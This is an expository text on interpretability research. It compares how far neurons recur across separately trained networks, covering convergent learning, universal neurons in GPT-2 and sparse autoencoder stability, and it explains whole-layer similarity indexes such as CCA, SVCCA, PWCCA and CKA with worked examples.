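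When the neurons in each of the four networks are sorted from most to least active, their average activations are similar across networks, but neurons of the same kind can have different ranks. One network's most active conv2 neuron responds to horizontal lines and has an average activation of 121.8, while similar neurons in two other networks average about 27. These differences do not affect the correlations, but they would affect a comparison that gives more weight to strongly active neurons.

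### Predicting a neuron from several others

If a neuron has no single counterpart, several neurons together may still reproduce it. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each neuron yⱼ in one network from a weighted sum of the neurons xᵢ in the other. They chose the weights to minimise

Σⱼ (yⱼ − Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ xᵢ)² + λ Σ |Wⱼᵢ|

averaged over the data. The second term is a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero, so a larger λ forces each prediction to rely on fewer neurons. One-to-one matching is the extreme case in which every row and column of W contains a single 1.

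| Layer | Neurons | No match above 0.5 | Error, no penalty | Error, λ = 0.001 | Error, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In conv1 and conv2, a penalty of 0.001 removed most of the weights and barely raised the error. With a slightly larger penalty in conv1, each prediction used an average of 4.7 neurons, with an error of 0.235. In conv2, the average was 2.5 neurons. The mappings for conv3 to conv5 worked poorly even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why.

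The strongest penalty gives an error of about 0.5 in every layer, which is probably close to the error of a mapping that predicts nothing. If so, the conv1 mapping explains about two thirds of the variance and the sparse conv2 mapping only about a quarter, so the 2.5 neurons used to predict a conv2 neuron leave most of its variance unexplained. The upper layers are even harder to judge. A small penalty of 0.0001 lowered the error in all five layers, in conv4 from 0.478 to 0.423. A penalty cannot improve the best possible fit to the data used for fitting, so the unpenalised mappings had either overfitted or not finished training. Li and colleagues mention that the optimisation may have found a poor mapping.

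"Convergent Learning" also clustered the neurons of both networks by the weights used to predict one network's neurons from the other's. Most of the smallest clusters in conv1 contained one neuron from each network, and some larger ones contained four from each. A second method, which clustered neurons by correlation, found groups of unequal size. In conv2, for example, four neurons in one network and three in the other respond to green objects. This fits the explanation that two networks can represent the same feature with different numbers of neurons, such as six face neurons in one and five in the other.

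Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn to span the same low-dimensional subspaces, but with different individual neurons. A subspace here means everything that weighted sums of a small group of neurons can express. They describe the first two layers as a mix of a local code, in which one neuron carries a feature that other networks relearn, and a slightly distributed code, in which a few neurons carry it jointly. A fully distributed code would have required a dense mapping between networks, with many neurons in one needed to predict each neuron in the other. The evidence for their account is decent in conv1, weaker in conv2, and absent in higher layers.

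### Matching groups of neurons

The clusters depended on choices such as thresholds and the number of groups. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) replaced the clusters with an exact definition of when two groups of neurons match. John Hopcroft co-wrote both studies.

They write a neuron's activations on all inputs as one long vector z. The span of a group of neurons is the set of all weighted sums of their vectors. A group X in one network and a group Y in the other form an ε-approximate match if

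- dist(z_x, span(Y)) ≤ ε·|z_x| for every neuron x in X, and
- dist(z_y, span(X)) ≤ ε·|z_y| for every neuron y in Y.

Each group must reproduce every neuron of the other with an error of at most a fraction ε of that neuron's length. Comparing spans makes sense because the next layer only takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can get the same information from either of two groups with the same span.

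In Pair 1 from the first section, one layer is the other rotated by 45 degrees. A group of two neurons in one layer exactly matches a group of two in the other, but no single neuron matches one in the other layer for any ε below 0.71.

The union of two matches is also a match, because adding neurons to a group cannot shrink its span. The union of all matches is therefore the unique largest one, which Wang and colleagues call the maximum match. The search for it starts with all the neurons in both layers and deletes any that the remaining neurons in the other layer cannot reproduce. A deletion can shrink a span, so neurons that passed before may now fail, and the check is repeated until nothing changes.

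A simple match is one that is not a union of smaller matches. The main theorem is that every match is a union of simple ones. The proof splits any match that isn't simple into smaller matches and repeats until only simple ones remain, which must happen because there are finitely many neurons. The sizes of the simple matches show how finely two networks correspond. Many simple matches of one neuron each would mean that the networks correspond neuron by neuron, while a few very large ones would mean that the layers correspond only as wholes.

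Wang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using five random seeds for each design, and measured what share of a layer's neurons belongs to the maximum match. The share was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in those of deep networks. It was higher near the input and, in accurate networks, near the output, which they attribute to the networks sharing the same images and labels. Even in these layers, few of the simple matches were small. They conclude that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons learns a similar representation across networks.

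This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but the two studies used very different standards. For a single pair of neurons with mean zero, an error of ε corresponds to a correlation of √(1 − ε²). At ε = 0.5 the two neurons must have a correlation of at least 0.87, and a correlation of 0.5 would pass only if ε were at least 0.87. The definition can also miss a feature that two layers share exactly. Suppose one layer has the neurons (s + a)/√2 and (s − a)/√2, and the other has (s + b)/√2 and (s − b)/√2, where s, a and b are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Adding the two neurons in either layer gives s, up to scale. Yet there is no match for any ε below 0.71, because Wang and colleagues require whole neurons to be reproducible, and each neuron also contains a or b, which the other layer lacks.

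At the end of the paper, they ask whether their result means that networks learn completely different representations or that subspace matching is a bad way to measure similarity.

### What a missing match can mean

The two main explanations for a neuron with no match are that the other network doesn't compute the feature at all, and that it spreads the feature over several neurons. Only the first is evidence against universality, though the second is a reason not to expect individual neurons to recur across networks.

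If a network spreads a feature evenly over k uncorrelated neurons, each has a correlation of 1/√k with a neuron that carries the feature alone. With four neurons, that correlation is 0.5, so a feature spread over four or more would count as missing in Li and colleagues' figures, even though summing those neurons recovers it completely.

When a linear mapping succeeds, as it often does in conv1, spreading is the better explanation. When it fails, as in conv4, the feature may be absent, but the fit may also have been poor, or the other network may compute the feature in a different layer, where Li and colleagues did not look. Polysemantic neurons and the high scores that whole layers often get suggest that spreading is common, though a few directions with large variance can also produce such scores. A share such as 92 per cent without a match is best read as an upper limit on how much is missing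 at that threshold.

### Rosetta neurons

Later researchers mostly tried to find matching neurons rather than count them. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues searched for them in eight image models, including classifiers, networks trained without labels, one trained on images with captions, and three that generate images. These models differ in architecture and task as well as seed, so any match is stronger evidence for universality than a match between two AlexNets.

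The researchers generated images with one of the generative models and showed them to the other networks. They then correlated the activation maps of neurons from all layers, over images and positions. Two neurons counted as a match if each was among the five neurons in its own model most correlated with the other. The researchers kept the generative model's neurons that had a match in every classifier or other recognition model under study, and merged near duplicates.

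A dataset typically yielded around 50 shared concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish that people like to be photographed with, these included the fish, a person's head, a hand and a shirt, as well as contours and shading. The researchers also used the matches to edit images. They emptied a beer glass in one picture by lowering the activation of a matched neuron and searching for an image that fitted the new value.

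The study reports fifty concepts but not the share of neurons that match. It sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's closest counterparts even if they are only weakly correlated. The researchers also warn about accidental correlations. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, "tongue" neurons in two networks both responded where the tongue would have been, so both may detect what usually surrounds a tongue.

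### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured the share of neurons that had a match in other networks. They compared five versions of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in random seed. They chose this as the most favourable case, to get a rough upper limit for models that differ in more than the seed. Using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), they correlated the activity of every neuron in one model with that of every neuron in the other four, across all layers.

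Their criterion fixes a weakness in the earlier work. The best of tens of thousands of correlations will be fairly high even if nothing special links the two neurons. So they also mixed each layer's neurons with a random matrix, which is roughly a random rotation, and found the best correlation with the mixed version. The excess correlation of a neuron is the difference between the two, averaged over the other models:

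excess = average over models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a randomly mixed neuron)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold, or just over 1 per cent. The share was 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small and 1.26 per cent in the language model Pythia-160M. They suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but say this remains open. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia-160M is about as small as GPT-2 small.

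These few neurons recurred consistently across models, since their best correlation in the most similar model was only about 0.1 higher than in the least similar one. Their closest counterparts were usually at a similar depth. The universal neurons also tended to be easy to interpret. Some respond to a single word, and others to a preceding comma, the position in the text, or places in Canada or Japan. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a universal neuron responds to the letter itself and more weakly to words that begin with it. Most universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond strongly, while the activations of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve.

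Many universal neurons have near duplicates within the same model, including 105 that respond to the start of a text. Li and colleagues assumed similar duplication in their face example. Because of these duplicates, semi-matching works better than one-to-one matching, which would have missed some of these neurons.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tracked universal neurons in five GPT-2 small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25, 50 and 75 per cent of training). They applied the 0.5 threshold to each pair of models and averaged the results. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74 to 5.56 and then 5.71 per cent. Over 80 per cent of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Most of the share at the last checkpoint was already present at the first, so the study cannot show when in the first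 quarter of training these neurons appear.

The share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on the threshold. At the last checkpoint it was 11.33 per cent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41 per cent with 0.6, so the figure of about 5 per cent partly reflects the researchers' choice of threshold.

Nandan and colleagues also switched neurons off by setting their outputs to zero. They reported that removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. If this holds, about 95 per cent of the neurons in the model's feedforward layers hardly matter. That would be very surprising, so the result needs replication. The milder claim that removing a universal neuron disturbs the model more than removing a typical one is plausible, since Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights.

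### Why larger models have a smaller share of matches

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied how the number of matching neurons changes with model size, using language models of up to 30 billion parameters and image models of up to 5 billion. They compared models from different families, so data and architecture varied too. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron. The number of matches grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give about four times as many matches, so the share that matches falls by about 60 per cent. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so having more candidate neurons does not explain the growth.

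Their explanation is a version of the spreading account. They assume superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so most features have to share neurons. Important features each get a neuron almost to themselves, and matching neurons appear in other networks. The remaining features are mixed together across neurons in ways that differ from network to network.

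They turn this into a small optimisation problem. Rank the features by importance, and let the importance of the feature at rank r be proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Let sᵣ be how strongly that feature dominates its best neuron, relative to everything else mixed into it. Training is then supposed to maximise

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. This gives sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. The total isolation then grows like r₀^β, and because the budget grows like N, the cutoff grows like N^(1/β). The number of features clean enough to match grows at the same rate. The measured exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2.

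The fit is weak support for the model because one can choose β to match the exponent. A better test is the model's second prediction, that matched neurons should become cleaner in larger networks while the others stay mixed. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues found roughly this. In image models, they asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether the images that most strongly activated a neuron had one thing in common. The share of neurons that met this test rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among the rest. In a language model, they used one matched neuron to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and false selections, compared with 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also responds to JavaScript. However, this is a single hand-picked comparison, and the researchers caution that matched neurons are only part of what networks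 share.

| Study | Networks compared | Criterion for a match | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Four AlexNets, different seeds | Correlation above 0.5, same layer | 83% of neurons in conv1, 8% in conv4 |
| *Rosetta Neurons* | Eight image models, different designs and tasks | Each among the other's five closest | About 50 concepts per dataset |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Five seeds per model | Average excess correlation above 0.5 | About 1% in GPT-2 medium, 4% in GPT-2 small |
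| Nandan and colleagues | Five GPT-2 small models during training | Excess correlation above 0.5, per pair | 4.74%, rising to 5.71% |
| Dravid, Bahri and colleagues | Language and image models from different families | Each the other's closest | Number of matches grows more slowly than number of neurons |

The percentages are not comparable across rows. Much of the drop from 83 per cent to 1 per cent may come from the stricter criterion and the change from image to language models.

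### Sparse autoencoders: a different unit

Gurnee and colleagues took the low shares of matching neurons they found as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders instead, which are small networks trained on the activations of one layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers treat those directions as the features. This helps with features spread over several neurons, but the list depends on the training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model, and changed only the autoencoder's seed. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared. Because the language model was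 the same each time, the other 70 per cent reflects the method and not a difference between networks. Following their approach, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as shared if one-to-one matching pairs it with the same partner by both its input and output weights, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for each. This test works only for autoencoders trained on the same model, because the axes of two models don't correspond. According to Nandan and colleagues, however, Lan and colleagues (2025) found significant alignment between the autoencoder features of different language models.

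The features that fail to recur may matter less than one would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in a separately trained autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Groups of unstable features, however, covered low-dimensional subspaces that did recur, and each training run divided those subspaces into features differently. Li and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about neurons in 2015.

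## How similarity indexes compare whole layers

Whole-layer indexes score the similarity of two layers without pairing their neurons, which avoids the problem of unmatched neurons. Klabunde and colleagues list more than thirty such indexes. These can give very different scores to the same two layers because each ignores different properties of the layers. The classic studies mostly used linear regression, CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA.

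### Comparing inputs instead of neurons

Even when researchers can't pair the neurons of two networks, they can pair the inputs, because both networks receive the same ones. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) asked how to assess whether two neural systems represent things similarly. By 2000 they had developed a procedure based on the distances between activations within each network. They wanted to explain how two networks could share content despite different weights, input encodings and numbers of hidden neurons.

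Pair 1, in which one layer is the other rotated by 45 degrees, shows why distances are useful. Suppose four inputs give the neurons (x, y) of the first layer the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The rotated neurons (u, v) then have the values (√2, 0), (0, −√2), (0, √2) and (−√2, 0). Every row of activations has changed, but the distance between each pair of inputs has not. For example, the first and second inputs are still 2 apart, and the first and fourth are still 2√2 apart.

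Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they compare brains with each other or with computer models. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed a method for such cases. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has three steps:

1. For every two inputs, compute how similar or dissimilar the layer's responses to them are, and put the results in an n by n table.
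2. Write the n(n − 1)/2 distinct entries of the table as one long list.
3. Do the same for the other system, and correlate the two lists.

With 100 inputs, each list has 4,950 entries, one for each pair of inputs, no matter how many neurons the layer has. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the table as a record of which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

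RSA is a family of indexes, because the researcher chooses the measures used in steps 1 and 3. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Kriegeskorte's group used Pearson correlation between response patterns in step 1 and rank correlation in step 3. Pearson correlation subtracts each pattern's average over the neurons, and a rotation changes that average, so this version of RSA can give different results for a layer and its rotated copy. Rotation doesn't affect the result if step 1 uses Euclidean distances.

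### Predicting one layer from another

The next indexes use the neurons again, but allow them to be combined freely. As before, X and Y are the two layers' activations on the same n inputs. Their columns are the layers' p₁ and p₂ neurons, and each column has mean zero. ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M, so ‖X‖² is the first layer's total variance times n − 1.

Linear regression predicts every neuron in X from a weighted sum of the neurons in Y:

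R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

The matrix B holds the weights, and the minimum is over all values of B. R² is the share of X's total variance that Y's neurons can reproduce. Li and colleagues' sparse prediction adds a penalty on the weights to the same fit.

R² depends on which layer is used to predict the other. Suppose X consists of one neuron, s, and Y consists of two neurons, s and 3a, where s and a are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. Y predicts X perfectly, so R² is 1. X predicts only s in Y, which accounts for one tenth of Y's variance, so R² in that direction is 0.1.

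### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats both layers alike. It looks for a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max over w and v of corr(Xw, Yv)

It then looks for the next best pair of weighted sums, on the condition that each is uncorrelated with the earlier sum from its own layer, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. If that layer has p₁ neurons, the result is p₁ correlations, each between 0 and 1. Researchers usually average them, or their squares:

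mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ₁) / p₁

No search is needed in practice. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, show how to get all the correlations from one matrix:

M = Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2)

Here Σ_X holds the covariances among X's neurons, Σ_Y those among Y's, and Σ_XY those between the two layers. The canonical correlations are the singular values of M, which are the factors by which M stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The two outer factors of the formula rescale each layer so that every direction in it has variance 1. CCA therefore ignores how much variance each direction originally had.

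Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, treat a layer as the subspace that its neurons span, as Wang and colleagues later did. The canonical correlations between two layers are then the cosines of the angles between their subspaces. Two layers that span the same subspace have canonical correlations that all equal 1, even if one layer's activations barely vary along some directions.

### SVCCA and PWCCA

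Because CCA ignores size, a direction of faint noise counts as much as the strongest signal in the layer. Two modifications address this problem.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) removes the small directions first. Raghu and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition to each layer, which finds its perpendicular directions of greatest variance. They keep enough of these to explain 99 per cent of the variance, run CCA on what is left, and average the correlations. If X̃ and Ỹ are the reduced layers, then

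SVCCA(X, Y) = mean CCA(X̃, Ỹ)

The appendix to *SVCCA* implements the 99 per cent rule by adding up the singular values, although variance is proportional to their squares. The two versions can differ a lot. Suppose a layer has neurons s and 10a, with variances 1 and 100. Measured by variance, 10a alone explains just over 99 per cent, so the rule drops s. The singular values are in the ratio 1 to 10, so 10a makes up only 91 per cent of their sum, and the appendix's version keeps s as well. Two studies that both report "SVCCA at 99 per cent" may therefore have compared different parts of the same layers.

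Raghu and colleagues justify the first step with an example. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A exactly. The other 150 are noise in B but useful in C. CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 whether A is compared with B or with C. If the noise is faint, the decomposition reduces B to about 50 dimensions and leaves C with 200. The SVCCA score is still about 1 in both cases because it averages over the dimensions of the smaller layer, so the difference shows only in the number of directions kept.

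Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but counts some more than others. Morcos and colleagues objected that a plain average treats every canonical direction as equally important, although networks don't need all the dimensions of a layer to perform well. They also saw many of the correlations still changing long after a network's performance had settled, which suggested that these belonged to noise. Their index is a weighted average:

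PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th canonical direction in X, with one value per input and scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the activation vector of neuron j. The angle brackets denote a dot product, so αᵢ measures how much of the layer's original activity lies along hᵢ. In an artificial test with known amounts of shared signal and unshared noise, adding noise dimensions sharply lowered the plain average but left the weighted average fairly stable.

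The weights come from X alone, so PWCCA(X, Y) and PWCCA(Y, X) can differ. The absolute values also make the weights depend on the individual neurons, so rotating X can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues prove that squaring both the dot products and the correlations removes this dependence and gives exactly the R² of an ordinary linear regression predicting X from Y.

### Which differences should an index ignore?

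CCA gives the same score if someone replaces X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix. Such a map can rotate a layer, stretch some of its directions, shrink others and shear the whole. Raghu and colleagues considered this invariance a strength, for a reason that is easy to check. Suppose the next layer computes σ(XW + β), where W holds its weights and β its biases. Replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W. Since

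(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW,

the next layer receives the same sums as before and the network's output doesn't change. If the network can undo the map so easily, it seems odd for an index to count it as a difference.

Kornblith and colleagues reply that this argument covers only what a network can compute with suitable weights. They point out that training has to find those weights, and that an invertible map can make this much harder. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance. Suppose one output neuron learns its weights on the layer (s, 3a), whose neurons have variances 1 and 9, and the loss is half the mean squared error. Each step of size η multiplies the remaining error in a weight by 1 − η × variance. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.9 for s and 0.1 for 3a. After five steps, 59 per cent of the error in the weight on s remains, compared with 0.001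 per cent for 3a. Rescaling both neurons to variance 1 would remove this difference in learning speed, but it would not change the layer's CCA similarity to any other layer.

They add that the sizes of directions are not arbitrary in trained networks. In their experiments, networks with different seeds had similar large principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance. These components largely determine the distances between examples, which have proved useful in applications such as transferring the style of one picture to another. An index that ignores size gives the same score to two networks that agree only in their largest components as to two that agree only in their smallest.

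Rotation, by contrast, preserves every distance and dot product between inputs, so it doesn't change the speed of learning in the example above. Rotations, reflections and reorderings of the neurons are all orthogonal transformations, and any index has to ignore reordering. Kornblith and colleagues also point out that networks usually start from random weights with no preferred direction, so applying a fixed rotation to a layer's activations throughout training would leave the possible courses of training just as likely as before.

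Uniform scaling, which multiplies all of a layer's activations by one positive number, only changes the unit of measurement, so an index should ignore it too. But an index that ignores both rotation and separate rescaling of each neuron ignores every invertible linear map, as CCA does. This is because the singular value decomposition splits any invertible matrix into a rotation, a separate rescaling of each axis and another rotation.

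This is a good case against CCA's invariance, but it doesn't fully establish the alternative.

The symmetries of ReLU networks include rescaling single neurons but not, in general, rotating a layer. Kornblith and colleagues, however, want a similarity index to change when single neurons are rescaled and stay the same when a layer is rotated. Klabunde and colleagues describe a variant of CKA that Godfrey and colleagues built around the transformations suited to ReLU.

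### When neurons outnumber inputs

Kornblith and colleagues also use a theorem to argue against CCA's invariance. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, an index that is unchanged by any invertible linear map can't distinguish one representation from another.

**Theorem 1.** Let X and Y be n by p matrices of rank n. If an index s is unchanged by invertible linear maps of its first argument, so that s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every Z and every invertible p by p matrix A, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

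Rank n means that no input's row of activations is a weighted sum of the other rows, which requires p to be at least n. The proof constructs a map A that turns X into Y.

1. The n rows of X span n of the p available dimensions. Choose p − n further independent rows that are perpendicular to all of them, and call this block K_X. If p = n, the block is empty.
2. Stack X on top of K_X to form a p by p matrix X′. Its rows are all independent, so it has an inverse. Build Y′ from Y in the same way.
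3. Let A = (X′)⁻¹Y′. This is a product of invertible matrices, so it is invertible.
4. Then X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of this equation read XA = Y.
5. Hence s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

When Z = X, the theorem gives s(Y, X) = s(X, X), so Y is as similar to X as X is to itself. Y could even come from an untrained network or a random number generator, since a random matrix of this shape almost always has rank n. Every CCA correlation would be 1.

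The indexes assume that every column has mean zero. The rows of such a matrix add up to zero, so its rank is at most n − 1 and the theorem does not directly apply. The proof still works on the first n − 1 rows of both matrices. The map it produces also sends the last row of X to the last row of Y, because each is minus the sum of the other rows in its matrix. The conclusion therefore holds for centred matrices of rank n − 1, and the problem can arise in a layer with as few as n − 1 neurons.

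Convolutional layers easily reach this size. A layer with 96 channels and 32 by 32 positions produces 98,304 activations per image, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Whether the theorem applies depends on how the researcher arranges the matrix. In the method Raghu and colleagues describe, a researcher comparing the same layer in two networks can treat each channel as a column and each position in each image as a row, which gives 96 columns and over 51 million rows. For different layers, whose positions don't correspond, the method treats every position in every channel as a separate column, so the columns can outnumber the rows.

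### From dot products to CKA

Kornblith and colleagues wanted an index that ignores rotation and uniform scaling and nothing more. They returned to the idea behind RSA, with the dot product as the measure of similarity between two inputs. The matrix XXᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, is the n by n table of these dot products for one layer, and YYᵀ is the table for the other. To compare the tables, multiply matching entries and add up the results:

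Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ

Each entry of XXᵀ is itself a sum over neurons, (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ = Σₐ XᵢₐXⱼₐ, and likewise (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = Σ_b Yᵢ_b Yⱼ_b. Substituting these and adding over the inputs first gives

Σₐ Σ_b (Σᵢ Xᵢₐ Yᵢ_b)(Σⱼ Xⱼₐ Yⱼ_b) = Σₐ Σ_b (Σᵢ Xᵢₐ Yᵢ_b)² = ‖YᵀX‖²

The left side of this derivation compares two tables of similarities between inputs. The right side takes the dot product of every neuron in X with every neuron in Y, squares each one and adds up the results. Comparing the tables is therefore the same as adding up the squared covariances between all these pairs of neurons, apart from a constant factor. The identity also lets one work with whichever matrices are smaller.

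Dividing by (n − 1)² turns the dot products into covariances and yields the linear case of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues had introduced in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. The general formula is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

K and L are the two tables of similarities between inputs, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts means. The similarities can be dot products or come from another suitable function, called a kernel. Kornblith and colleagues also tried the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs' activations and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. An HSIC of zero means that the layers are independent when certain kernels are used, but with dot products it means only that no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron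 in the other.

HSIC still depends on the unit of measurement, because doubling all the activations in X makes it four times as large. Dividing by the values that each layer gets against itself solves this and gives centered kernel alignment:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

For dot products and centred columns, this becomes

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables when each is written as one long vector. Linear CKA lies between 0 and 1, because its numerator is a sum of squares and no cosine exceeds 1. It equals 1 exactly when the tables are proportional, meaning that one layer is a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the other (possibly with extra neurons that are always constant).

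Centring, or subtracting each neuron's mean activation, is important because uncorrelated neurons can otherwise appear aligned. Suppose two layers have one neuron each, and the neurons are uncorrelated but both have mean 3 and variance 1. Without centring, the average product of the two activations is 9 and the average square of each is 10, so the alignment is 9²/(10 × 10) = 0.81. With centring, it is zero. ReLU neurons never output negative values, so their means are usually well above zero and the problem would be common without centring.

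The formula is older than its use by Kornblith and colleagues, who applied it to layers of neural networks and explained how it relates to CCA and regression. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, trace the alignment of two similarity tables to Cristianini and colleagues in 2001 and the emphasis on centring to Cortes and colleagues in 2012. The linear version is identical to the RV coefficient, which statisticians have had since 1976.

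### The same overlaps with different weights

That relation becomes clear when one breaks each layer into its principal components. Let uᵢ be the i-th component of X, written as one value per input and scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be its variance times n − 1. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. The squared dot product cᵢⱼ = ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² measures how far two components overlap, from 0 to 1. Three of the indexes are then weighted sums of the same overlaps:

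- mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ / p₁
- R² for predicting X from Y = Σᵢⱼ λᵢcᵢⱼ / Σᵢ λᵢ
- linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

CCA counts all overlaps equally. Regression weights them by variance in the layer it predicts, and CKA weights them by variance in both layers. If two layers share one direction with variance 9 and another with variance 1, CKA counts the first 81 times as much as the second.

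Mean squared CCA, R² and CKA are points on a continuous scale defined by canonical ridge, a regularised form of CCA that replaces the weight λᵢ with λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) and does the same for μⱼ. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalisation, κ = 0 gives mean squared CCA and very large κ gives CKA. Making κ large for X and zero for Y gives R². They advise against intermediate values for exploratory work because researchers would have to choose κ, which would make "similarity" harder to interpret.

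The orthogonal Procrustes method rotates X to bring it as close as possible to Y and measures the distance that remains. A normalised version, which Klabunde and colleagues list as normalised Bures similarity, divides the sum of the singular values of XᵀY by ‖X‖ · ‖Y‖. Like CKA, it ignores rotation and scaling, but it gives less weight to the directions with the largest variance because it does not square the variances.

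### Scores for three small examples

The toy pairs show how much the weights matter. Pair 1 compares (x, y) with its rotated copy (u, v). Pair 2 compares (s, 3a) with (s, 3b), which share only the small neuron. A new Pair 3 compares (s, 3a) with (t, 3a), which share only the large one. Each single-letter variable has variance 1, and s, t, a and b are uncorrelated.

For Pair 1, the squares of the four covariances between the layers are each 1/2, so they add up to 2. Each layer's own covariance matrix has two entries of 1 and the rest are 0, so its norm is √2. CKA is therefore 2/(√2 × √2) = 1.

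In Pair 2, the layers covary only through s, which has variance 1. Each layer has variances 1 and 9, so the norm of its covariance matrix is √(1² + 9²) = √82, and CKA is 1/82. In Pair 3, the shared covariance is 9 and its square is 81, so CKA is 81/82.

| Index | Pair 1: rotated copy | Pair 2: small neuron shared | Pair 3: large neuron shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
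| PWCCA | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| R² | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Normalised Bures similarity | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.012 | 0.988 |

These values use the exact variances and correlations. With a finite set of inputs, chance correlations would shift them.

Every index scores the rotated copy as equivalent to the original. CCA gives Pairs 2 and 3 the same score because in both cases the layers share one direction out of two. CKA gives the two pairs scores near opposite ends of its scale, but the feature that the layers of Pair 2 share exactly barely affects that pair's score.

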